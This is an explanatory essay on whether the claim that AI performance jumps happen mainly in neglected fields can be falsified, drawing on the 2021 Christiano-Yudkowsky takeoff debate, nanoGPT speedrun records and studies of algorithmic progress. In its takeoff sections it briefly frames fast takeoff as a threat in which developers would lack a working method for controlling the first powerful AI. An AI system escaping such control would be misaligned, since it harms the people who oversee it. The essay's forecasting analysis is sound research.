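# Whether the neglect explanation of AI performance jumps can be falsified

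## The neglect explanation and why it is disputed

Most progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is gradual, but a few systems have performed much better than earlier ones. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program that DeepMind built to play the board game Go, beat one of the world's strongest players, when earlier programs had reached only strong amateur level. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later became far better than other programs at predicting the shapes of proteins. Some people who study the future of AI take these jumps as a sign that much more powerful AI could also arrive abruptly. Others think the jumps show rather little, because so few people had been working seriously on these problems before.

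This more sceptical view rests on the neglect explanation, which is that large jumps in performance occur mainly on tasks people had put little effort into, and that jumps on a task become rarer as effort on it grows.

According to the neglect explanation, when hardly anyone has tried to build a strong Go program, many good ideas remain unused, and a well-funded team can use a lot of them at once. In a crowded field, where many people already work toward the same measure of success or much money is spent on it, rival teams have used up the easy ideas, and a newcomer has to improve on their work. The companies building the most capable AI spend enormous sums on it, so if jumps are a feature of neglected fields, AlphaGo's leap gives little reason to expect a similar one from them.

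The neglect explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient. Someone can look back at any jump, find some sense in which the field was neglected, and go on expecting smooth progress. This is why it is disputed whether any evidence could prove the explanation wrong.

### What counts as a jump

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years earlier the new result arrived than the previous trend predicted. It comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI.

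jump in years = (new value − trend value) ÷ yearly progress

The trend value here is the level the old trend would have reached by the date of the new result. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and the trend adds 2 units a year. The trend value is now 610. A new record of 800 is 190 units above that, which makes it 95 years early at 2 units a year.

Many technologies grow by a percentage each year rather than by a fixed amount, and the calculation then has to use that percentage. If the record in the example had been growing by a third of one percent a year (which is also 2 units on 600), the step from 600 to 800 would represent about 86 years of growth. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of about 81 years. With the same data, assuming percentage growth instead of a fixed yearly increase makes the jump 14 years smaller.

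AI Impacts developed this method for its historical study, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which counts a jump of at least ten years as substantial and one of at least a hundred years as large. The researchers found large jumps, but in technologies they had picked because their progress looked abrupt. They also judged case by case whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a departure from it to mean anything, since a new point off the trend line is unsurprising when the data are sparse or erratic.

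Identifying a jump also requires judgment about the trend and the metric. After two leaps in a row, AI Impacts generally accepts the faster pace as the new trend, so a third leap of the same size may not count as a jump. The choice of metric matters too, since a new cotton gin might transform the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day while barely changing the cost of cleaned cotton. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical AI system whose IQ triples every year. Its makers publish a paper in a minor journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely the year it goes from 66 to 200. The IQ trend is the same in both years, but almost any measure that people care about would show a sudden jump in the second.

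The formula divides by yearly progress, so the same advance counts as a larger jump in a slow field, and a field in which few people work will often progress slowly. In the first example, the trend added 2 units a year and the record of 800 was a jump of 95 years. If the trend had added 20 units a year, it would have reached 700 by the time the record arrived, and the same record would have been a jump of 5 years, too small to count. The arithmetic alone would therefore produce some link between neglect and large jumps, even if good ideas were no easier to find in neglected fields than in crowded ones.

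### The argument over takeoff

The leaps matter because of an older argument about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the speed of takeoff by the time between those two points. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, debated takeoff speed with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought takeoff might last anywhere from hours to a few years, while Hanson expected it to spread over decades, more like the Industrial Revolution.

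Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, later took the gradualist side. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first, and that version will already change the world a great deal. He tied this claim to the growth of world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expects output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A one-year doubling without an earlier four-year doubling would be a fast takeoff.

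In the autumn of 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the question in writing, mostly in long online chats whose transcripts the institute published. Yudkowsky accepted that inventions have forerunners, but objected that a forerunner with nearly all of the technology may have almost none of the effect. He pointed out that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go while adding only a little new technique to what AI researchers already had. His favourite comparison was the nuclear reactor, where builders may change hardly anything and get a very different result. If each round of splitting atoms sets off 0.999 times as many splits in the next round, the reaction dies away, but if it sets off 1.001 times as many, the reaction grows without further help.

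A rival account attributes jumps to the lumpiness of a field, meaning how far its progress depends on a few large discoveries rather than many small ones. A lumpy field could jump no matter how many people were working in it. Christiano thought AlphaGo's jump happened because a large laboratory took an interest in Go, where the best earlier results had come from individual programmers and small projects. He also considered the jump smaller than Yudkowsky did, and his own estimates put AlphaGo somewhere between five and ten years ahead of schedule.

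AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* is closer to Christiano's view. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI with something like the full range of human abilities.) It finds no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare, but it leaves the question open.

### What each side stands to gain or lose

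If neglect explains the jumps, Yudkowsky loses his best recent evidence from AI itself against Christiano's forecast of smooth progress. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 would be examples of what happens when a well-funded laboratory enters a poorly funded field. Christiano could accept that the jumps happened and still keep his forecast.

However, that forecast relies on both the neglect explanation and the assumption that the work leading to the most powerful AI will be crowded when it happens. Christiano expected it to be very crowded. He guessed in 2021 that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he was betting on something more like trillions before takeoff. When Yudkowsky asked whether his view depended on the decisive research being mainstream, Christiano agreed that it did.

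Yudkowsky could accept the neglect explanation and still expect a fast takeoff. He argued that new technology very often appears where there is too little investment for several teams to be trying the same thing. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny share of all the money going into transport, and the first atomic pile for a small share of military research. Similarly, trillions could be invested in AI while the system that mattered came from a prototype outside the mainstream. On this reading, the neglect explanation even supports his view, because it implies that jumps happen in neglected areas. The disagreement is then about whether any such areas will be left, which the record of past jumps can't settle by itself.

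The explanation matters more to Christiano's position, because without it the jumps are direct evidence against his view. If progress jumps about as often in crowded fields as in neglected ones, heavy spending on AI does not make a sudden jump less likely. He was far from certain of his view, though. He gave a probability of about 30% to a fast takeoff by his own definition, and 10% to 20% to the more extreme kind of scenario that Yudkowsky had in mind.

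The dispute matters because someone who wrongly attributes past jumps to neglect might prepare for a slow takeoff and face a fast one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* contrasts the two cases. A slow takeoff would leave time to test AI systems slightly weaker than humans, watch how they behave and involve governments, and the outcome would depend on many competing companies and states. In a fast takeoff, whoever built the first such system would need a working method for controlling it before having seen anything like it.

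Neglect also came into the debate, less obviously, through human evolution, which Yudkowsky relied on heavily. Chimpanzee and human brains are much alike, yet only humans build spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Traits that evolution selects for change gradually, he argued, but other traits can change very fast once selection happens to reach them. AI companies, by contrast, will aim at usefulness from the start. This is the neglect explanation with natural selection in place of investors, and it depends on targeting, meaning how directly the effort is aimed at the ability that jumps. Yudkowsky answered that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced a small change that opened up an enormous range of abilities, so changes of that kind must exist.

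He also objected to the overall way Christiano argued in the essay. As he read it, Christiano took smooth progress as the default, found a reason to set aside each exception, and then returned to the default as though there had been no exceptions.

### How a claim can fail to rule anything out

It is reasonable to set aside an exception that really is different, but not if no exception could ever have counted against the claim. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong, or at least make it hard to go on believing. For example, "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable, but adding "unless conditions are unsuitable" makes it unfalsifiable if the speaker doesn't list the unsuitable conditions in advance.

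The neglect explanation is a claim about what usually happens, so one jump in a crowded field would not refute it, but several could. Suppose a supporter gives each of ten crowded fields an independent 10% chance of a jump over the next five years. One jump would be unsurprising. Five or more would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time, and the supporter would then have to revise the explanation or the assumptions behind the estimate. Christiano made a similar point to Yudkowsky about isolated events. He said that citing an event to which he had given a 10% chance counts for little against his view, unless the person citing it had given it a higher chance without making worse predictions for the times when nothing dramatic happened.

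All of this works only if everyone knows beforehand which ten fields are the crowded ones. There are two ways to lose that knowledge.

Supporters can protect the neglect explanation from counterexamples by choosing the measure of neglect after the event. For example, a task might have 300 researchers but small budgets and very little computing power. A supporter can cite the budgets if a jump comes and the number of researchers if none does, so the task could never be a counterexample. This can happen without bad faith. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky asked how surprised Christiano would be if one company suddenly released really good machine translation the following year. Christiano said he would first have to learn how many people Google had working on translation and how much money it made from it. That is a sensible answer, but it means that the explanation couldn't be applied to translation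 until somebody had looked up the numbers and decided which of them mattered.

The other is to decide only after the event which people and projects were working on the same problem, and so belonged to the same field. When the Wright brothers flew, few others were seriously building heavier-than-air machines, but many people were working on flight if balloons and airships count. Yudkowsky noted the same thing about AlphaGo. Companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of its size and computing power was trying to build a similar system. AlphaGo's field was therefore neglected if it included only Go programs, but among the busiest in the world if it included all software.

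Defining a field narrowly enough can make almost any jump fit the neglect explanation, because the people who make a breakthrough are nearly always among the few who were trying exactly that approach. Suppose that, after years of enormous spending on AI, a small group found a new technique and got far ahead of everyone else within months, which is the event the debate is about. A supporter could still defend the explanation by saying that AI was crowded but the new technique was not. Classing a field as neglected only after a jump has occurred in it is called relabeling. Yudkowsky and Christiano were soon arguing about a possible case of it in EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from very little practice.

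## What the explanation predicts and what it rules out

EfficientZero beat all previously published results on a test that gives a program only about two hours of play to learn each Atari game. Yudkowsky thought this might refute Christiano's view. They argued about it over two days in November 2021, and Christiano set out what he was and was not claiming.

Christiano said he would be surprised by a giant jump on a problem where many people are making slow, steady progress, and that he would not expect such jumps to account for most of the progress. He also said that many people will usually be working on a problem if it is worth a lot of money. He offered both claims as descriptions of what typically happens, and therefore as his best guess about AI powerful enough to transform the world.

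The claims can fail separately. Frequent giant jumps in crowded fields would count against the idea that crowds make progress smooth. So would a crowded field where most of the progress came from two or three jumps, even if jumps were rare. The idea that money attracts people would fail if very valuable problems often had hardly anyone working on them.

Together, the claims also rule out a jump of great commercial value in a nearly empty field, which the neglect explanation alone allows. A supporter who explains such a jump by calling the field neglected has to admit that people were ignoring a valuable problem. Calling Go or Atari games neglected requires no such admission, because little money is at stake. When Yudkowsky asked Christiano what would seriously challenge his view, Christiano named jumps of this kind, in which clever insights in uncrowded fields lead to big applications of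 AI. He said he would be really surprised if EfficientZero's method turned out to be a crucial ingredient in teaching robots, because much larger and better-funded teams were already working on that.

Christiano also ranked some fields from least to most crowded: learning Atari games from very little practice, language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected the work that leads to transformative AI to be far more crowded than any of these.

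### What makes a jump more or less likely

Christiano said the probability of a jump depends on how fast earlier progress was, how many people worked on earlier projects and how directly they aimed at the metric, and the size and aim of the new project. The probability falls steadily as these factors become less favourable to a jump, but it never reaches zero.

He applied this to the Atari test. He guessed that the amount of practice a program needed had fallen about fourfold one year and twofold the next, so another fourfold improvement wouldn't be shocking. He also thought that DeepMind had not designed its earlier program, MuZero, to learn from so little practice, so he could infer little from the company's size about how hard the record was to beat. If DeepMind had seriously tried this test and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10% to 20% chance of making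 big progress.

Targeting matters because many people can work in a field without trying to improve the metric that jumps. In another of the 2021 conversations, with Christiano and Yudkowsky, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra applied this to the Wright brothers. On her reading of Christiano's view, progress should be smooth on metrics that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Almost nobody was trying to improve the height a machine could fly, so a jump in that metric doesn't count against his view.

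### Why more people should mean smoother progress

A commenter on the debate reduced the disagreement to a model with two parameters, the lumpiness of a field and the total effort going into it. For a given lumpiness, more effort makes progress smoother, so a forecaster needs to know both.

Carl Shulman, a researcher in the conversation with Christiano and colleagues, used the law of large numbers to explain the effect of effort, since averages become steadier as they include more items. Suppose each researcher makes one improvement a year, and the standard deviation of the improvements' sizes equals their average. With four researchers, the year's total will typically differ from its average by about 50%. With 400, it will differ by about 5%, because the relative variation shrinks with the square root of the number of researchers. A year with twice the normal progress would therefore be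 unremarkable in the small field but practically impossible in the large one.

This averaging fails if a few discoveries are vastly larger than the rest. With some very uneven distributions, the combined size of all discoveries is on average only about twice that of the largest one, whether there are a hundred discoveries or a million. Adding researchers to such a field would speed up progress without making it smooth.

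Shulman thought the history of technology, including computer science, shows that single ideas don't usually produce such large gains. He still expected AI progress to accelerate wildly once AI systems were improving their own hardware and software. But he thought it unlikely that a single algorithm would also produce a huge leap at the same moment, which he called a "separate, additional miracle".

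Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked why the smooth history of ships and bridges should count as evidence about AI. Whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that reasons as well as a human scientist, he argued, doesn't depend on whether bridges grew gradually or in sudden leaps. Yudkowsky agreed, and said nobody could have predicted the Wright Flyer by studying the industries that came before it. Their objection has some force, because how suddenly progress comes could differ from one field to another. But Shulman also had evidence from AI, noting that in many areas where people had kept working, it took decades to pass through the range of human ability.

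### How large a jump should be

If neglect explains jumps, a measure of neglect should also help to predict their size. The formula and numbers below are hypothetical, and nobody in the debate used them. Suppose a field's performance rises with the logarithm of all the effort people have put into it, so that every doubling of effort brings the same gain. A new project then achieves

gain = k · ln(1 + x/C)

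where C is the past effort, x is the effort in the new project, and k is a constant that turns effort into performance.

Suppose a field has 20 person-years of past work and normally gains 2 more each year. An ordinary year then improves performance by k · ln(1 + 2/20), or about 0.095k. If a project of 40 person-years, such as ten people working for four years, enters the field, it adds k · ln(1 + 40/20), or about 1.1k, which is about 11.5 years of progress at once. The table compares this with larger fields that also grow by a tenth each year.

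| Past effort (person-years) | Added in an ordinary year | Jump from a 40-person-year project | Project needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 11.5 years | 32 person-years |
| 200 | 20 | 1.9 years | 319 person-years |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.2 years | 3,190 person-years |

The small field's jump comes from the size of the project relative to everything done before. It doesn't come from measuring the jump against a slower trend, because all three fields were progressing at the same pace before the project arrived.

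Other assumptions give a similar pattern. If performance rose with the square root of effort, the project would be worth about 15 years of ordinary progress in the smallest field and 0.2 in the largest. If every person-year brought the same gain, the figures would be 20 years and 0.2. The smallest field would then still jump, even though easy ideas never run out, because its ordinary pace is so slow. To show that crowded fields use up their easy ideas, researchers would therefore have to compare the gain per person-year.

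The formula makes the explanation easier to refute. Suppose a 40-person-year project produced a ten-year jump in the largest field. According to the table, such a jump normally takes 3,190 person-years, so each person-year in the project would have achieved as much as about 80 ordinary ones. Several such results would suggest that the field was lumpy, unless someone had miscounted the effort. That is easy to do when measuring effort by people, money and computing power gives different totals.

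Evidence from neglected fields could also count against the explanation. Performance shouldn't jump in a neglected field that nobody enters, so a lack of jumps there proves nothing. But if large, well-aimed projects kept entering neglected fields and gaining only a year or two of progress, neglect would be a poor guide to where jumps happen.

### Whether crowds cause smooth progress

Even if crowded fields do progress more smoothly, the smooth progress may be what attracts the crowds, as another reader of the debate suggested. When a field offers many small improvements that each pay for themselves, ordinary researchers can contribute and companies have reason to hire them. Few people join a field that depends on a handful of large discoveries, because most who joined would achieve nothing.

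If that is right, heavy spending on AI shows only that today's methods are improving steadily and profitably, and a large discovery could still lie outside them.

Christiano's claim that money attracts people partly answers the objection that crowds choose fields where progress is already smooth. If people choose problems for the value of solving them, they will also crowd into valuable fields where progress is lumpy. Governments, for example, have funded fusion research for decades without getting a commercial reactor. But people surely also consider their chance of making progress, so some of the link between crowds and smoothness probably comes from the kind of field that attracts them.

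If effort smooths progress, jumps in a field should shrink as more people join it. If smooth fields merely attract people, progress should already have been smooth when the field was nearly empty. Following a single field as it grows is more informative than comparing many fields at one moment, which can't settle the question because both accounts predict that the crowded ones will be smooth. The best cases would be fields that received money for reasons unrelated to how promising the work was, such as a rich donor's enthusiasm.

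### What the record of AI suggests

The nanoGPT speedrun is one field that observers can follow almost from the start. In this contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible, using eight graphics processors of the same type. By May 2025, 21 innovations affecting nearly every part of the model had made training about 15 times faster, or about 14% faster per innovation.

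METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 NanoGPT speedrun records from 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, about 31 times faster. The last 56 records contributed only a factor of about two, averaging a little over 1% each. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists changes that saved only a second or a second and a half.

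The neglect explanation predicts that gains will shrink as a field fills up, as they did in this contest. Part of the shrinkage may come from contestants publishing smaller steps as competition increased, but the pace of improvement per month fell too. A more serious problem, as METR points out, is that the record omits failed attempts, so nobody knows how much work each gain took. The contest also began with a run of moderate improvements, none dominant, so progress may have been smooth from the start, as the reverse account would suggest.

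AI agents later made far more attempts at a related contest, in which entrants may change only the training algorithm and some settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Both beat the best human result, and the better one cut the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, a gain of 2%. That fits the idea that few easy gains were left, but the rules also barred most of the changes that might have produced larger ones.

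Progress in language models as a whole looks lumpier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated which inventions had reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. An earlier study had put the total reduction between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from small models and measured how much more computing power the models then needed. Most improvements had reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and the combined reduction from all those tested was less than a factor of ten.

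The researchers traced most of the remaining gain to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older neural network that reads text in sequence, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They also found a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. The researchers estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023, to which the transformer contributed 352-fold and the better balance 3.7-fold. Together, the two changes made up 88% of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

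This is awkward for Christiano, who did not expect jumps to account for most of the progress in a crowded field. He could answer that language modelling wasn't crowded when the transformer appeared in 2017. His ranking put the language modelling of 2016 only one step above the Atari test. However, he made that ranking in 2021, when the transformer's importance was already clear.

It is also unclear whether the transformer was a jump. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its advantage over a basic LSTM at about 77-fold with the computing power of 2017. At their average rate of progress, about 2.1-fold a year, that equals nearly six years of progress, less than the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial. But that average includes the transformer itself. Without the two big changes, total progress in the study is only about 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 9% a year, and a 77-fold gain would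 take 50 years at that rate. Real progress was probably less abrupt than the comparison with a basic LSTM implies, because researchers had already used attention, the transformer's central mechanism, in machine translation for about three years.

The transformer's advantage then grew as companies trained larger models, so a single lumpy idea produced part of its benefit gradually. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms may do worse than existing ones in small trials and better in large ones. A weak version of such an algorithm might look like a failure instead of giving the early warning Christiano expects, so the first large run could come as a surprise.

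Much of this depends on extrapolation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that the study projects its results to training runs about 100,000 times larger than any it tested. Epoch AI also suspects that better training data explains much of the improvement, and the study included no experiments on data.

Patel and Han (2026) ran such experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, training small models with different combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. Many people can divide the work of collecting and filtering text into small steps, so these results favour the view that progress is smooth. But the oldest model they used, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so their experiment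 covers only the years after the largest change in design. The results are therefore also compatible with a field where rare large discoveries separate long periods of steady improvement.

A new idea can also speed up progress in a crowded field without causing a jump. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in 2024, when AI was already attracting enormous investment. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI abilities then rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Two years at that pace puts the field nearly two years ahead of its old trend, with no single jump. The neglect explanation doesn't rule out such a speedup, so a forecaster who accepts it could still be wrong about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

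### Neglected tasks, neglected ideas and sudden spending

The claim that neglect caused a jump can mean that few people were working on the task, that few were pursuing the winning idea, or that someone suddenly spent much more than before, and each meaning leads to different predictions.

The speedrun was a neglected task when it began in 2024, but the ideas its contestants needed came largely from a crowded field. METR found that ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas that contestants adapted made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented made it 1.6 times faster. Progress from borrowed ideas slows once contestants have used what others already know, and an expert could partly predict it by listing the known methods that nobody had tried on the task. Christiano made a similar point about EfficientZero. He thought that simply combining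 two existing methods would have comfortably beaten the old record, and that academics in the area would have expected this.

A neglected idea can produce a jump even on a task many people are working on. But if neglected ideas count, supporters of the neglect explanation can attribute almost any jump to neglect, so the explanation is testable only if it is limited to neglected tasks. A jump on a task many people were working on then counts against it, even if only three people had been pursuing the idea behind the jump.

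Sudden spending can cause a jump in a crowded field without any new idea. In the hypothetical field with 2,000 person-years of past work, a project of 4,000 person-years would produce the same 11.5-year jump as the 40-person-year project in the smallest field. The Manhattan Project is the usual example of spending on this scale. Christiano's account of AlphaGo combines a neglected task with a sudden rise in spending.

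A large company can easily spend a hundred times as much on Go as everyone before it, but no company could do that in a field that already takes up a noticeable share of the world's investment. Heavy spending on the most powerful AI therefore gives good protection against jumps that come from money alone, but less against jumps that come from a neglected idea, which might need only a few people and an ordinary budget.

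Plotting performance against total effort instead of the date is one way to tell these causes apart. If money alone caused a jump, the new result should lie further along the same curve as the earlier ones. If a new idea caused it, the result should lie well above the curve. Borrowed ideas would also put a result above the curve, unless total effort included the work done in other fields to develop them.

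## Measuring neglect by people, money, compute and engineering

Researchers need to measure total effort before they can plot performance against it, and there is no agreed way to do so. In the 2021 debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly talked about how many people were working on a problem. A test of the neglect explanation could also use spending, computing power ("compute") or industrial engineering (the work of building large, reliable software). These four measures can give different estimates of effort for the same field.

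### Researchers

National statistics offices count researchers by the rules in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which separates researchers from technicians and other supporting staff. The manual also distinguishes a headcount from full-time equivalents, which measure working time. Full-time equivalents are the better guide to neglect, since 200 professors who each spend a tenth of their time on a problem add 200 to the headcount but do about as much work on it as 20 full-time researchers.

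Official figures on research staff are too broad to measure the neglect of a single AI problem. The OECD's *Research and Development Statistics* (2022) go back to 1981, but they group people by occupation and by sector, such as business or higher education. They include the number of researchers in a country's companies, but not the number working on Go.

The number of researchers in a single field has to be estimated. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers as a stand-in for the number of researchers in three areas of AI, including language models. This method gives more weight to researchers who publish more, which partly accounts for differences in talent. But it misses unpublished work, and companies often keep their best work to themselves.

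Company staff numbers avoid that problem, but they include people who don't do research, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper cites estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Hiring more salespeople, for example, would add to that growth without making the research field more crowded.

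Even a perfect count of researchers would treat everyone's work as equally likely to produce a breakthrough. When Yudkowsky said that not many people were doing basic research on machine translation, Christiano asked how many full-time equivalents that meant. Yudkowsky guessed that there might be 300 programmers worldwide, but said most were applying existing techniques to another language or making some tiny change that would beat the record by 1.2% and earn a publication. If only ten of the 300 were trying anything new, the field was neglected in the sense Yudkowsky cared about, despite its size. No official statistic counts the people trying something new, so that number depends on somebody's opinion of their work.

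### Money

Research spending covers people, equipment and computers in one total, but totals from different years are hard to compare because salaries change. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, dealt with this by converting money into a number of researchers:

effective researchers = research spending ÷ yearly wage of a scientist

The OECD explains that a field's number of effective researchers is the number of scientists it could employ if it spent its whole research budget on hiring them. A laboratory that spends $30 million a year, in a country where scientists earn $150,000, has 200 effective researchers, even if it employs only 80 people and spends the rest of the money on equipment.

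Bloom and colleagues used this measure to compare how much progress each unit of effort brings as a field becomes more crowded. Keeping up Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computer chip density, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity was falling sharply in other industries. This is good evidence that crowded fields use up their easy ideas, but weaker evidence about jumps, because progress could require 18 times as many researchers and still come in occasional leaps.

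Converting spending into a number of researchers works less well for AI, because so much of the money goes on computers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. At a wage of $500,000, that $4.1 billion would count as 8,200 researchers, even though it paid for computing rather than staff. Another $2.7 billion went on running models for customers, which isn't research. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its remaining expenses, so an outsider can't work out how much the company spends on researchers.

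Spending is also hard to adjust for inflation. The price of a given amount of computing falls quickly while wages do not, and Cunningham and colleagues say that no ready-made price index fits this mix. If a field spends the same sum every year, mostly on computers, its real research effort may be growing fast.

Total spending can also overstate how many people have a chance of finding something. One company might spend $100 million on one approach, while 500 small groups together spend the same amount on 500 approaches. The small groups are probably less likely to have all missed an idea than the company is to have missed it.

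### Compute

Compute can mean several things. *Training compute* usually means the calculations used to produce a finished model, and *experimental compute* usually means the calculations researchers use to try out ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the word to mean the computing power that runs AI systems when they do the research themselves.

Training compute is the easiest to find out about, because outsiders can often estimate it once a company has released a model. But the final training of released models is a small part of what companies spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over more recent periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic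 training data, unreleased models and other research. Measuring how crowded a field is by its finished models alone would therefore leave out about 77% to 90% of this spending.

These are shares of spending, and compute could be divided differently. A final training run keeps the processors busy, whereas experiments lose processor time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Denain and Wu therefore expect a dollar spent on experiments to buy less compute than one spent on the final run.

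Spending has grown so quickly that old figures are a poor guide to how crowded AI is today. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Some of that compute now does the work of researchers, which a count of human researchers would leave out. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI systems writing code for the company had grown 100-fold in six months.

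Compute is worth measuring because some ideas may be out of reach without it. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test. If so, hundreds of academics with small computers could work on a problem for years without finding or testing its best ideas.

A shortage of compute doesn't always hold a field back. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers before budgets reached their present size. They cited a lack of talent more often than a lack of compute as a limit on their choice of projects. A small computing budget may not show that a field was neglected, because its researchers may have had little use for more compute.

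### Engineering

Large companies can also do engineering work that academic groups find hard. They can put dozens of people on one piece of software, build tools to run thousands of experiments, and rewrite another team's complicated program until it works reliably.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about an Atari record set by EfficientZero. A small academic group had held the previous record with a program that was good at predicting what would happen next in a game. DeepMind's MuZero made cruder predictions but used them to search through possible moves. EfficientZero combined the better predictions with the search. Christiano thought the academic group had not done this because DeepMind's search was hard to reproduce. Soon afterwards, DeepMind published its own test of such a combination, which performed about twice as well as MuZero alone.

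On this account, the field lacked somebody to do a known and rather tedious job. A university researcher who spends a year reproducing another group's program may have no new result to publish, but that doesn't matter to a company that only wants a better program. Protein folding, long the "bastion of small academic groups" according to Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, may have had the same weakness.

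No standard statistic records the engineering effort behind a performance jump. Headcounts that follow the *Frascati Manual* give the same total for 100 engineers on one program as for 100 engineers spread across 50. The manual also defines research and development as work aimed at new findings, so reproducing a known method may not count, even when a jump depends on it.

Researchers could use rough substitutes, such as the size of the largest team that has worked on one program, the number of engineers who maintain software that the whole field uses, and whether any group apart from the inventors has a working version of the best known method. Private companies rarely publish such details, so these measures would be more reliable for academic fields than for the companies that usually cause the jumps.

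### An invented field

Suppose researchers write programs to predict a glue's strength from its recipe, and a standard test shows which program is best. Before anyone knows whether performance in the field will jump, an assessor decides how many people and how much money, compute and engineering a field must have to count as crowded.

| Measure | Crowded from | The glue field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
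| Full-time-equivalent researchers | 100 | 300 | Crowded |
| Research spending per year | $20 million | $48 million | Crowded |
| Compute spending per year | $5 million | $0.5 million | Neglected |
| Engineers on shared software | 20 | 5 | Neglected |

A company now enters the field with 25 people, most of them software engineers. It spends $8 million on compute in its first year and beats the record by a margin equal to 12 years of earlier progress. A supporter of the neglect explanation can argue that the field was neglected, because the newcomer used 16 times as much compute in a year as everyone else together. A critic can answer, with equally accurate numbers, that 300 researchers had been working on the problem full-time.

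The first two rows are nearly the same measurement, because the salaries of 300 researchers, at $150,000 each, make up $45 million of the $48 million spent. Counting them as two separate reasons to call the field crowded would count the salaries twice. An even split, with two measures on each side, therefore does not settle whether the field is crowded.

### Past effort and nearby effort

The table shows one year's effort, but the assessor could also have added up all the work ever done in the field. Economists call the yearly amount a flow and the accumulated amount a stock. Two fields with the same flow can have very different stocks. Suppose each has 300 researchers this year. If one has tripled in size every year, its stock is about 450 person-years. If the other has grown by 5% a year for a very long time, its stock is about 6,300 person-years, or 14 times as much.

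Whether to measure neglect by accumulated work or by the number of current researchers depends on why crowding is supposed to prevent jumps. Accumulated work is the better measure if crowding prevents jumps because earlier researchers have already used the easy ideas. The number of current researchers is better if the reason is that a rival will probably find any good idea a few months earlier or later. A field that thousands of people once worked in and then abandoned would be crowded by the first measure and neglected by the second.

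Counting every past year's effort at full value will make the field look more crowded than it is if each new generation of models makes part of the earlier work useless. Whitfill and Wu (2025) note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that algorithms that suit a small language model may be bad for a much larger one.

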